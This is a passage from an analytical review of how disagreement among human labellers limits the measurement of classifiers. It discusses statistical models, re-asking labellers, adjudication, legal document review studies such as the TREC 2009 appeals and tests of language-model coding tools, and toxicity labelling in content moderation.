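
Recent versions report more than a single answer. *STABLEVAL* (2026), designed for scoring AI systems with human or machine judges, gives each judge a confusion matrix and each item an ambiguity score. If that score measures the remaining doubt about one true answer, as it would in Dawid and Skene's model, it is a poor measure of genuine ambiguity, and the two calendar entries would count as almost completely clear.

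### Models that keep group disagreement

One remedy is to allow several true answers. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes one true answer per group of labellers. The analyst first assigns each person to a group, for example by age or profession. The model assumes that a labeller either gives their group's answer or lapses and answers at random, with probabilities that reflect their own habits. Fitting the model produces a likely answer for each group on each case and a competence score for each labeller. If everyone in the divided office who read the request narrowly came from one department, and the analyst grouped people by department, the model could report both readings without lowering anyone's competence score for the disagreement.

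Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 labellers, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. On divisive items the two groups held opposite views. As the share of divisive items grew, Dawid and Skene's model, majority voting and three other standard methods remained accurate about the majority's answers and became steadily worse about the minority's. NUTMEG recovered most of both. Its competence scores also had a correlation of 0.81 with the labellers' true competence, against 0.58 for MACE, its closest relative among the older models. (The simulated labellers behaved exactly as NUTMEG assumes, so the test shows what the method can do when its assumptions hold.)

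Smaller groups of labellers require more labels per item. In a simulation with a 10% lapse rate, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy about a group that made up 30% of labellers, but 15 were too few to reach that accuracy for a group that made up 10%. This is partly because five randomly chosen labellers have a 59% chance of including nobody from the 10% group.

The choice of groups matters most, because the model counts anyone who disagrees with their own group as making a mistake. If the narrow readers are scattered evenly across age groups, a model that groups people by age counts their labels as errors, just as Dawid and Skene's does. Conversely, if one team learned from an outdated manual, a model that groups people by team would treat the team's mistake as the correct answer for that team.

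Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used texts that people of known age, gender, race and education had rated for politeness and offensiveness. They trained classifiers on the labels and compared the predictions with the answers of people outside the training set. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on majority answers or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The raters disagreed a great deal about offensiveness, but apparently not along demographic lines.

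### Asking the same people again

Re-asking needs no groups. If everyone slips at the same rate $s$ on a question with two answers, a person's two answers differ at the rate $2s(1-s)$, like the labels of two neighbouring films. With a self-consistency rate of $c$, the slip rate is therefore

$$s=\frac{1-\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

In the careless office $c$ is 68% and $s$ comes out at 20%. Real offices will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a third office also has an 80/20 split, and its reviewers repeat their own answer on 82% of entries. Their slip rate is then 10%. If a share $q$ of them hold the narrow reading, the dissenting answers come from narrow readers who do not slip and from the others when they do:

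$$q(1-s)+(1-q)s=0.20$$

This gives $q=0.125$. So 12.5 points of the 20-point floor would remain without slips, and the other 7.5 points come from slips. With 400 repeated answers, which are fairly cheap to collect, the 95% range for the remaining part runs from about 10 to 15 points, precise enough to be useful. Researchers in content moderation have built a similar correction, called disagreement deconvolution, into the scoring of classifiers.

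The method fails if people remember their first answers. If half the reviewers in the careless office repeat their first answer from memory, self-consistency rises from 68% to 84%. The formulas then give a lasting part of 13.6 points, even though the office has no genuine disagreement. Mixing the repeated cases with new ones and waiting a few weeks helps.

The formula also misses stable mistakes, because a reviewer who misread the instructions will misread them again and answer consistently. It errs in the other direction when it counts honest wavering as slips, which makes the lasting floor look too low. In Sifar and Srivastava's study, people choosing between gambles did not always choose the same way twice, and it would be odd to call every change of mind a mistake. Someone who finds a document borderline may answer differently on different days and would not withdraw either answer.

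### Adjudication and stated reasons

Adjudication means asking someone, usually senior, to settle the cases on which first answers conflict. It works well when the conflicts come from carelessness. When they come from different readings of the same case, a single adjudicator merely picks one reading, and everyone who held the other appears to have made a mistake. It is better to ask adjudicators to mark each conflict as a clear error or an arguable call, as lawyers have done with documents from TREC, a US programme for evaluating search systems. But adjudicators may also disagree about which calls are arguable.

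Another approach is to have labellers judge their own mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied this to natural language inference, a task with three possible answers for how one sentence relates to another. Four trained labellers worked through 500 sentence pairs from a collection in which earlier labellers had disagreed. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

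A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason for it. One annotator labelled a pair about Jesuits in Asia but gave a reason about a speaker who does not understand. That reason seems to belong to another pair, and all four annotators rejected it, including the one who wrote it. Annotators still accepted 1,712 of their 1,933 reasons (89%). The pairs had received 878 distinct labels, of which 129 (14.7%) were errors.

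Most of the variation remained after the review. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, a drop of about a third in the excess over one label. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows for several labellers), rose from 0.35 to 0.50. When a label was instead kept only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted the reason for it, the average fell to 1.28 labels and alpha rose to 0.69.

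Weber-Genzel and colleagues preferred annotators' judgments of their own work to those of their peers, and this choice can decide whether a label counts as an error. In one example, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators had to judge the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction but later withdrew the reason. The study's definition therefore makes the label an error, even though two of the other three annotators found the reason sensible.

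The procedure can understate or overstate genuine ambiguity. Annotators who read three other people's reasons may drop a defensible minority view because they feel outnumbered or someone has talked them out of it. They may also recognise their own sentences and defend them. An annotator can also give a bad reason for a correct label.

Collecting more votes does not replace the second look. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all 878 labels by how likely each was to be an error, and scored each ranking by average precision, which is higher when the real errors are nearer the top. A random ranking scores 14.7%. Ranking by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label scored 32.5%, and ranking by how rarely the three other annotators accepted the label's reasons scored 46.5%. Using GPT-4 to judge the reasons scored 31.3%, but that model dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about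 what current models could do.

### A measurement model for labels

With people's verdicts on their own and each other's reasons, researchers can try to estimate several sources of disagreement at once. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement, like a survey answer, and split what can affect a label into four components:

- **Instance difficulty** makes an item hard for everyone, as a blurred picture does.
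- **Annotator bias** is a person's stable tendency across items, such as strictness or lack of expertise.
- **Situational noise** comes from tiredness or distraction and changes from one occasion to the next.
- **Relational alignment** is the tendency of certain people to interpret items in the same way as each other, and it stands for genuine differences in reading.

They applied the model to the data from Weber-Genzel and colleagues. In their main test, they used 7,710 verdicts on whether a reason makes sense to estimate how much the chance of a "yes" varies with the item, the person who wrote the reason, the person who judged it, and the pairing of writer and judge. The variation should come mainly from the items if a task has one shared truth, and mainly from the writers and pairings if people hold different truths.

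| Source of variation | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of writer and judge | 0.23 |
| Writer | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is closer to one in which people hold individual truths, but their results support this only weakly. Variation between writers and between pairings is much smaller than variation between items, the opposite of what their formal criterion requires. The judges account for the most variation because some of the four were stricter than others, but a stricter judge does not necessarily hold a different view of the sentences. Chew and colleagues also concede that a pair may agree because they share a shortcut or the same training.

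In a second analysis, Chew and colleagues examined who withdrew their own reasons. The odds of withdrawal varied greatly between annotators (a standard deviation of 1.19 in log-odds, so a difference of one standard deviation more than triples the odds) and hardly at all between items (0.05). They take this as further evidence of stable individual tendencies, but it fits just as well with some annotators being more careless or readier to admit a mistake. With only four annotators, the estimate of how much they differ is also rough.

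A third analysis counted departures from the consensus label as "errors" and found that ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of one. But the study called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, so its definition nearly guaranteed a link. The estimate of situational noise is the weakest. It requires repeated answers, and Chew and colleagues produced these by coding the same judgment in two ways. Nobody labelled the items a second time, so the estimate cannot show how much tiredness or distraction mattered.

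The main test also cannot separate one-off lapses from a person's settled view of a particular item, because each judge gave only one verdict on each reason. Its statistical model combines the two in a leftover variance fixed at about 3.29, which is more than the four estimated terms together. Chew and colleagues recommend that future projects collect repeated judgments to tell the two apart.

### Annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty

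In medicine, specialists often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses instead of one answer. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied skin photographs for which several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions, out of 419 possible ones. They distinguish inherent uncertainty, which arises because the photographs fit more than one condition, from annotation uncertainty, which arises because only a few fallible people have judged each case.

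A simplified case with two possible answers shows the difference between annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty. If three of five readers report a fracture, and every possible share of the profession reporting one was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that most of the profession would report a fracture is 66%. If 60 of 100 readers do so, the probability is 98%. Annotation uncertainty is almost gone, but 40% of readers still disagree, so the inherent uncertainty is as large as before.

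Stutz and colleagues drew many possible sets of "true" probabilities that fit the dermatologists' rankings, and scored classifiers against each set. In at least a quarter of the cases, the most likely condition changed noticeably often from one draw to the next. In one case, it could be either a hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, or a melanoma, a dangerous cancer. A classifier's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. The usual practice of scoring against a single fixed answer typically made the classifiers look better than they were.

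These results depend on how much the analyst trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues say the right level of trust is generally unclear, so they repeated the analysis over a range of levels. In the simplified example, counting each of the five readers as two raises the 66% to 73%, and unlimited trust removes the annotation uncertainty by assumption. They also note that consistent disagreement between experienced dermatologists may be a sign of an inherently uncertain case, but that unclear instructions can produce the same pattern on an easy one. Their method measures the disagreement but doesn't identify its cause.

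### Checking against a later outcome

Later evidence can catch consistent mistakes that asking labellers again would miss. If a fifth of radiologists always overlook a certain kind of fracture, they will give the same answer each time and defend their reasoning. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as the CT scans that verify findings in some X-ray collections, will show that they are wrong.

The outcome shows that an answer was wrong, but not why. A radiologist may have overlooked a visible fracture line, or the X-ray may not have shown the break at all, in which case nobody made a mistake. Looking at the X-ray again alongside a scan that shows the break can help tell these cases apart. If readers can now point to the line, this counts as a mistake. But people who know the answer tend to see things they could not have been expected to see before, so this check overstates the number of mistakes.

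Outcomes may also be less certain than they seem. Skin specialists treat histopathology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, as the gold standard. But *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which the average kappa between observers was only about 0.5. When a laboratory result contradicts a dermatologist's diagnosis, it may therefore be only a second opinion.

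Checked cases are rarely typical either. Hospitals order scans when an X-ray is doubtful or a patient is not recovering, so error rates among scanned patients do not apply to other patients. Many tasks also have no later outcome to check labels against. If a judge rules that calendar entries are communications, the ruling changes which answers count as correct from then on, but it does not show that reviewers who had excluded them were careless.

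### Signal or carelessness

Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in labels should be kept. Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for differences in labelling that have legitimate reasons. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that preserving such variation is a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the diversity of human values. They define errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and worry that a majority vote erases legitimate minority views along with the errors.

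In support, they cite a finding about preference datasets, which record which of two chatbot answers people prefer and which developers use to train new models. They write that more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets contain disagreement, and that fewer than 25% of those cases are plain annotation error. The finding comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which supports the first figure better than the second.

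Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of roughly 10,000 examples in MultiPref and 24% of roughly 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these examples and sorted them by apparent cause. Length was the most common (38% and 44%, respectively), and others included formatting, vague requests and differing views on when a chatbot should refuse. They report that factors of this kind influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

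The "fewer than 25%" seems to be what remains after subtracting that 75%, and it does not measure labeller error. The study's "Errors" category (14% and 24%) covers faults in the chatbots' answers, which one labeller may notice and another may miss or forgive. No category covers labellers' carelessness. The causes also overlap, since the percentages for each dataset add up to about 160, so a labeller may have slipped on a pair that also differs in length. The team inferred the causes by reading the examples afterwards, without asking the labellers again, and its members agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). A hurried labeller who picks at random between a long answer and a short one can produce the same label as a labeller who prefers short answers. The study shows that most disagreements have a plausible legitimate explanation, but not that the explanation is true.

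Older work treats disagreement mainly as noise. Even Ivey and colleagues, who want to keep disagreement between groups, argue that training on raw labels gives too much weight to mistakes and spam. Their politeness experiment supports this, since simple majority voting gave better predictions than the raw labels. If most of the variation had been stable opinion, discarding it should have made the predictions worse. The share of mistakes depends a lot on who does the labelling. Trained annotators withdrew about 11% of their reasons on review, in a collection chosen because people disagree about it. Crowd workers paid a few cents per batch are probably more careless than trained annotators, so an organisation that uses them should expect to be able to remove more of its measured error floor.

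Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that most datasets contain both labelling mistakes and genuine ambiguity, and that the usual way of separating them is circular. Researchers take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Only evidence from outside the vote counts can settle the question, and that evidence is often missing. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, the major public preference datasets either had one annotator per example or merged several people's answers into one label, which leaves no disagreement to re-examine.

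## Legal document review: mistakes or differences of opinion

Researchers have re-examined disputed decisions in legal document review to see whether somebody had simply made a mistake. In a civil lawsuit, one side sends the other a production request describing the documents it wants, such as everything about the shredding of records. The other side marks each of its documents as responsive or not, which lawyers call coding, and hands over the responsive ones unless legal privilege protects them. Large cases involve millions of documents. Junior lawyers, known as first-level reviewers, do most of the coding under written instructions from the senior lawyers on the case. Many firms also use predictive coding, or technology-assisted review, in which programs learn from the reviewers' codes.

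Lawyers score a review by recall, the share of responsive documents that it found, and precision, the share of documents it marked responsive that really are. If 100 documents are responsive and a review marks 80, of which 60 are right, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 67%. The error rate is less useful because responsive documents are usually rare. All these scores need a reference standard, which in practice is somebody's judgment of which documents are responsive.

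### How often reviewers disagree

To choose a supplier, a company gave the same 28,209 documents to seven teams of lawyers, five from document-review firms and two from law firms. Each team had the same coding manual and about three hours of training on the case. In *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* (2011), Barnett and Godjevac analysed the teams' codes for 12,130 families, each consisting of an email and its attachments. All seven teams agreed on 43% of the families. The teams marked between 23% and 54% of the families responsive. The company never found a winner, because it did not trust either law firm's codes as a standard for judging the others.

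Averaging the minority share of votes over all families gives a rough estimate of 16% for the error floor, which is somewhat too low because each family received only seven votes. Barnett and Godjevac concluded that many of the documents with split votes are ambiguous, and proposed leaving the clear ones to computers and the ambiguous ones to people. But a vote of four to three could also mean that three teams were careless.

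Other studies report overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both mark responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) summarises one by Ellen Voorhees, who in 2000 compared three sets of relevance judgments on 49 general search topics and found overlaps between 42% and 49%. She took the level at which people agree, about 65% precision at 65% recall, as a practical upper bound for search systems. It is not a true upper bound, because all five computer-assisted reviews that Grossman and Cormack examined exceeded it.

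In 2010, Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two teams re-review 5,000 documents from a US Justice Department inquiry into Verizon's merger with MCI. The teams agreed on 70% of the documents, but their overlap was only 28%, because overlap excludes the many documents that both teams rejected. Each team's overlap with the original review was about 16%.

A senior Verizon lawyer then settled the 1,487 documents on which the two teams disagreed. One team's codes had an F1 of 68% against the resulting standard but 28% against the original review. The first standard inflates the team's score because it treats every answer that both teams gave as correct, but the original review was also open to doubt.

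### The appeals at TREC 2009

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, use a game to show why agreement rates cannot separate mistakes from differences of opinion. Eleven experts in electronic discovery, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, judged by eye which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. They made nine different selections, and some pairs agreed on as few as 12% of the Ts. Yet the height of every T differed from its width by more than 5%, so a ruler would have settled each one. The game shows that people can disagree widely about questions with definite answers, but it does not show that a document's responsiveness is such a question.

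The best evidence on document review comes from the 2009 round of the TREC evaluations. The organisers wrote seven mock production requests for a collection of emails and attachments from Enron, the failed energy company. Law students and professional reviewers coded about 7,000 documents for each request. The teams whose search systems TREC was testing could then appeal against any code they disagreed with. The senior lawyer who had written the coding guidelines for that request made the final ruling.

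*Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports 2,976 appeals after a first pass over 49,285 documents. The paper gives this as 5% of the documents, but its figures work out to 6%. The senior lawyers upheld 2,652 of the appeals, or 89%.

Grossman and Cormack found that most of the overturned codes were mistakes rather than differences of opinion, although they had expected most to concern ambiguous documents. They sampled up to 50 overturned codes for each request and each direction of change, about 620 in all. One of them read each document and classified it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree about it. They judged the senior lawyer's ruling to be the only reasonable one in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%. Only about 5% were arguable.

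Many of the mistakes are hard to explain except by inattention. For the request about destroying documents, a reviewer had marked an email as non-responsive even though its writer said he or she would be "shredding 'till 11am". For a request about fantasy football, a reviewer had rejected an email asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. Other documents are arguable. In one, the writer asks where the company should store original guarantees, which may or may not be a question about document retention. In another, the writer jokes about "manly Monday night Football", and the guidelines excluded jokes about football unless they referred to a particular team, player or game.

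Grossman and Cormack estimated that about 0.45% of all the documents were arguable. They multiplied the 5% of documents that drew appeals by the 90% of appeals that succeeded, and then by the 10% of those that they treated as borderline, though that 10% includes documents on which they thought the senior lawyer was clearly wrong. Excluding those documents and using the exact counts gives about 0.3%, or some 135 documents. That number is more significant than it sounds, because only about 4,900 documents in the sample were responsive.

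### Weak points in the argument

The estimate covers only documents that drew a successful appeal. Nobody re-read the 46,309 documents that drew no appeal, and if 2% of those were arguable, they would add more than 900 to the 135. Grossman and Cormack reply that the teams had every reason to appeal codes they disagreed with, so the lack of an appeal suggests agreement. But a team and a reviewer can agree by chance on a document that a third lawyer would code differently. The study also left out the 324 failed appeals, which may well include many close calls, since in each one a competing team and a senior lawyer read the same document differently.

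The judges were not neutral. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests, and Cormack had taken part with one of the competing teams. The sample consisted only of overturned codes, so they also knew that a senior lawyer had rejected each first answer. They acknowledge that they were not independent and published the documents so that others could check their judgments.

Grossman's second look at her own rulings is more worrying. Cormack had re-read 100 documents from her request and called nine of her rulings arguable and one wrong. Grossman then coded these ten again without seeing the earlier answers. She repeated her ruling on five, called two arguable and reversed three, including one on a plan to delete spare copies of a list of credit approvals. The ten were the hardest of the hundred, so her overall consistency was probably much better. Still, she agreed with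 Cormack about only one of the nine documents he found arguable. Two experts who work closely together could not agree on which documents are arguable, so an estimate of 0.3% is not very firm.

Grossman and Cormack's phrase "simple human error" is also too broad. Two of the seven requests account for 1,245 of the 1,552 documents that reviewers wrongly marked responsive. For those two requests, the senior lawyers overturned more than half of the "responsive" codes. Errors on that scale look more like a shared misreading of the instructions than lapses of attention. Better instructions would remove such errors, but a program trained on the first-pass codes would learn them.

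The guidelines also made many documents clear that would otherwise have been ambiguous. In their earlier article, Grossman and Cormack sorted 211 responsive documents that reviewers had missed for two of the requests. They judged 65% to be responsive on any reasonable reading of the request and 4% to be arguable. The other 31% were responsive only because the senior lawyer had adopted a particular reading in the guidelines. For example, the guidelines counted automatic warnings about full mailboxes as documents about deletion, and an email about a child's football match as one about football. The reviewers had the guidelines, so missing these documents was a mistake. If the guidelines had not covered them, the documents would have been ambiguous, like the calendar entries in the divided office.

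*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, a later study by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, examined review under vaguer criteria. The documents came from a lawsuit in Ireland worth about $1 billion, in which the administrators of a failed insurance company sued its former auditors. Experienced barristers worked in pairs, and each also coded a tenth of their partner's documents. Agreement within pairs ranged from 56% to 97%, depending on the category of document. For one category, agreement was 89% in one round of review and 56% in another. When barristers used a four-point scale, they were at least two points apart on 11% to 20% of documents, so many of the disagreements were not close calls. Solicitors who knew the case well checked some of the work and disagreed with the barristers about as much as the barristers disagreed with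 each other.

The team, which included Cormack, concluded that a "gold standard" of relevance is unlikely to exist. This is much less optimistic than the 2011 view, but the evidence is compatible with both. Some barristers made the mistake of losing track of the criterion. One kept marking at least 86% of documents responsive long after three colleagues had almost run out of responsive ones. Others understood the criterion differently but defensibly. Harbison and colleagues did not count the disagreements of each type, so their study gives no figure to compare with the 0.3%. It does suggest that the floor in a real case with broad criteria could be much higher than at TREC.

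### The dispute over human review

Grossman and Cormack's comparison of computer-assisted and manual review helped persuade courts and firms to accept predictive coding. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) objected that people were using such studies to argue that lawyers no longer needed to check the results. They tested this argument on a large real case by having first-level reviewers code documents that a program had already selected. Subject-matter experts then coded a random sample blind to provide the reference standard. The paper reported that human review raised precision by almost 16 percentage points and slightly lowered recall.

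In *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the figures were wrong and calculated new ones from other statistics in the article. They also argued that the study could not show that human review was superior, because it compared one form of computer-assisted review with another and covered a single case. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021) admitted the miscalculation in a response and published the full counts.

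| Source of the figures | Precision, program alone | Precision, with reviewers | Recall, program alone | Recall, with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 80.7% | 96.4% | 75% | 72.3% |
| Grossman and Cormack's recalculation | 80.7% | 89.3% | 75% | 71.7% |
| Corrected by Keeling and colleagues | 77.8% | 86.0% | 75% | 71.6% |

Keeling and colleagues maintained their conclusion. The 8-point gain in precision meant that reviewers had kept hundreds of thousands of non-responsive documents out of a production of about four million, and F1 rose slightly, from 0.764 to 0.782. Grossman and Cormack had called this an "unremarkable" trade of recall for precision. The corrected numbers support both descriptions, and which one matters more to a client depends on whether it fears handing over too much or too little.

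The two sides argued about the arithmetic but not about the reference standard. The reviewers and the experts disagreed on 251 of the 1,602 sampled documents, or 16%, and the calculation counts each disagreement as a reviewer's mistake. Neither side reported re-reading those documents, as Grossman and Cormack had done with the TREC appeals. The loss of recall depends on 57 documents that reviewers rejected and experts accepted. If the experts had miscoded 5% of the sample, they would have made about 80 mistakes, which is more than 57.

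### Language models and the choice of reference standard

Language models can now code documents from written instructions, without learning from thousands of coded examples. The scores in the three studies below depend heavily on whose codes counted as correct.

In *Beyond the Bar*, Omrani, Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 on documents from a live US lawsuit. The model rated how responsive each document was, using a prompt based on the senior lawyers' first set of written instructions. Senior lawyers on the case coded a random sample as the reference standard, and they could see both the first-level codes and the model's output.

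In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (2026), Keeling, Mangum and colleagues compared how human reviewers and aiR, a commercial tool from the software company Relativity, coded 1,600 documents from a client's past legal matter.

Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave also published a larger test of aiR in June 2026, on 45,004 documents from a public archive of the opioid industry. A document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. In *Results Are In*, Keeling describes the documents as deliberately difficult. One expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents blind and found 73 responsive. Measured against the expert's coding, a team of 24 reviewers working with an older machine-learning tool had a recall of 64% and a precision of 39%.

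| Documents | Whose codes counted as correct | Model's recall | Model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live lawsuit (2024) | Senior lawyers who saw the model's output | 96% | 60% |
| Past client matter (2026) | Human reviewers | 89% | 85% |
| Opioid archive (2026) | One expert, working blind | 88% | 29% |

The precision figures are not directly comparable, because precision tends to fall when responsive documents are rare, and the three collections had different mixtures.

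**First-level codes** give the highest error floor because that floor includes the reviewers' slips. At TREC, a program that matched every final ruling would have disagreed with the first-pass codes on 5.4% of the documents, with a recall of 71% and a precision of 78%. The opioid archive is a more extreme case. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reports that the first-level reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and that the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted. A program that coded exactly like the expert would therefore appear to fail, with a recall of about 39% against the reviewers' codes. If reviewers share a misreading, however, a program that copies it looks better than one that follows the instructions.

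**A single expert's blind codes** remove the reviewers' mistakes but add the expert's own. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* discusses a follow-up in the opioid study, in which researchers showed the expert aiR's reasoning on documents he had marked non-responsive. Out of 151 close calls, he changed ten to responsive and six more to borderline. If those changes were right, his first coding had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Cameron notes that the changes may have been wrong, since a fluent explanation can persuade without being correct. Nobody tested whether aiR's reasoning could also persuade him to reject documents he had accepted. Accepting the changes would have a modest effect on aiR's scores. If it had flagged all ten, its precision would rise from 29% to about 33% and its recall from 88% to 89%.

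Senior lawyers normally see the answers they are judging, as Omrani and colleagues say, but showing them the model's answers makes their adjudication a weaker basis for measurement. If the expert in the opioid study could change his mind after reading a model's reasoning, so could the lawyers who scored GPT-4. Any bias towards the model would raise its scores and make the estimated floor too low. TREC's method had a similar drawback. Its senior lawyers ruled only on disputed documents, so errors that the teams and reviewers shared stayed in the reference standard.

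An expert's consistency with their own earlier judgments gives some idea of how much error may remain once other people's slips are removed. Cormack and Grossman cite their earlier study of a state archivist who judged the same documents twice. The two rounds had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the question, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.75 to 0.89. On the opioid sample, the stricter setting of aiR had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, or an F1 of 0.59. The comparison is loose because the documents and the people were different. A person's consistency also doesn't set a ceiling, any more than agreement between people does. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the tool's disagreement with the expert was reducible, at least with better instructions.

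Cormack and Grossman also dispute the headline result. The 64% recall comes from a process in which first-level reviewers had the final say, while aiR's 88% was measured without that check. When the reviewers have the final say over both, the older tool reaches 64% and aiR about 60%. The reviewers rejected a third of the documents the expert judged responsive, so no program could have done much better with them making the final decision. Cormack and Grossman invented a competing method, so they have an interest in the result, but their calculation uses the study's own data. They also trained a simple program on 2,000 first-level codes, and its overlap with the expert was 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the reviewers whose codes it was trained on. With only 73 responsive documents in the sample, that difference could be chance, though it is what one would expect if some of the reviewers' mistakes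 cancelled out.

Cameron proposes repeating the persuasion test in both directions, with an independent expert above the first one. This would require few documents, since aiR and the expert disagreed on only about 170 of the 1,000 in the opioid sample. A second lawyer could code those blind, along with some on which aiR and the expert agreed, in case both had made the same mistake.

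## Content moderation: whose judgment counts as correct

Content moderators decide which posts and comments an online service should remove, hide or leave up. On large platforms, programs make most of these decisions, and developers score the programs against one of two targets. The first is the platform's written policy, whose authors can say what it means. The second is what people find toxic or hateful, which nobody has the authority to settle.

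### Two targets with different floors

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, showed how much the choice of target matters. They had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal views, another received a short definition of hate speech, and the third worked from detailed guidelines.

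| Instructions | Agreement between two annotators | Kappa | Error floor against a random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 | 15–26% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 16–28% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 3–6% |

The last column is calculated from the agreement rates using the Cover–Hart inequality. The short definition did not raise agreement. Annotators who had the definition disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave personal views, so they probably relied on their own opinions too.

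Detailed guidelines lowered the error floor sharply by asking annotators to apply a policy instead of giving their own opinions. People still disagreed about the posts as much as before, so a program that applied the guidelines perfectly would contradict the personal view of a randomly chosen annotator at least 15% of the time. Röttger and colleagues recommend that anyone who collects labels decide in advance whether to record opinions or apply a policy, because a collection that mixes the two does neither consistently.

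### How much audiences disagree

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of the social media comments that survey participants rated from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic". One dissenter on one question was enough to count, so the figure sounds worse than it is. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives a more useful figure for a collection of 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 people. If every rating above "not toxic" counts as toxic, two raters disagree 35.9% of the time. The error floor, measured against a random rater, is then between 23% and 36%. The collection is balanced, so it probably contains far more borderline comments than an ordinary feed, where the floor would be lower.

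Hate speech is rare, which can make agreement look better than it is. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of about 24,000 tweets in which crowd workers reached 92% agreement. Only 5% of the tweets were labeled hate speech by a majority of workers, and only 1.3% unanimously. Most of the agreement was therefore about tweets that hardly anyone labeled hate speech.

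Some of the disagreement is between demographic groups. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely to rate random comments as toxic. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with crowd workers from 50 countries, whose nationality significantly affected how hateful they found the same comments.

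These differences make a standard classifier less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Jury Learning*, a program that predicted one score per comment missed the ratings of Asian participants by an average of 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and those of Black participants by 1.12. But groups explain only part of the variation. Giving the program each rater's demographic groups reduced the average error across all raters from 0.90 to 0.81, and giving it the individual rater's identity reduced it to 0.61. Most of what the program learned about people was specific to individual raters, such as how strict they were.

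### Scoring against each person's settled answer

The disagreement deconvolution estimates how well any program could do against the audience's opinions once careless answers are gone. Its target is each labeller's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues applied it to a collection from Jigsaw, a Google unit, with 1.8 million comments and 4 to 10 labellers for each. The method has four steps:

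1. Find cases where the same person labelled the same comment twice, and calculate how often the two answers differ. The Jigsaw collection has about 100,000 repeated labels. Because people waver more on contested comments, the team did this separately for 20 bands of comments, sorted by the share of labellers who called them toxic.
2. Convert each band's rate of self-contradiction into a slip rate, with the same formula that gave the slip rate in the law offices.
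3. Use the slip rate to work out how the settled answers on each comment divide.
4. Draw ten settled answers for each comment at random, and score the program against every one of them instead of against the majority.

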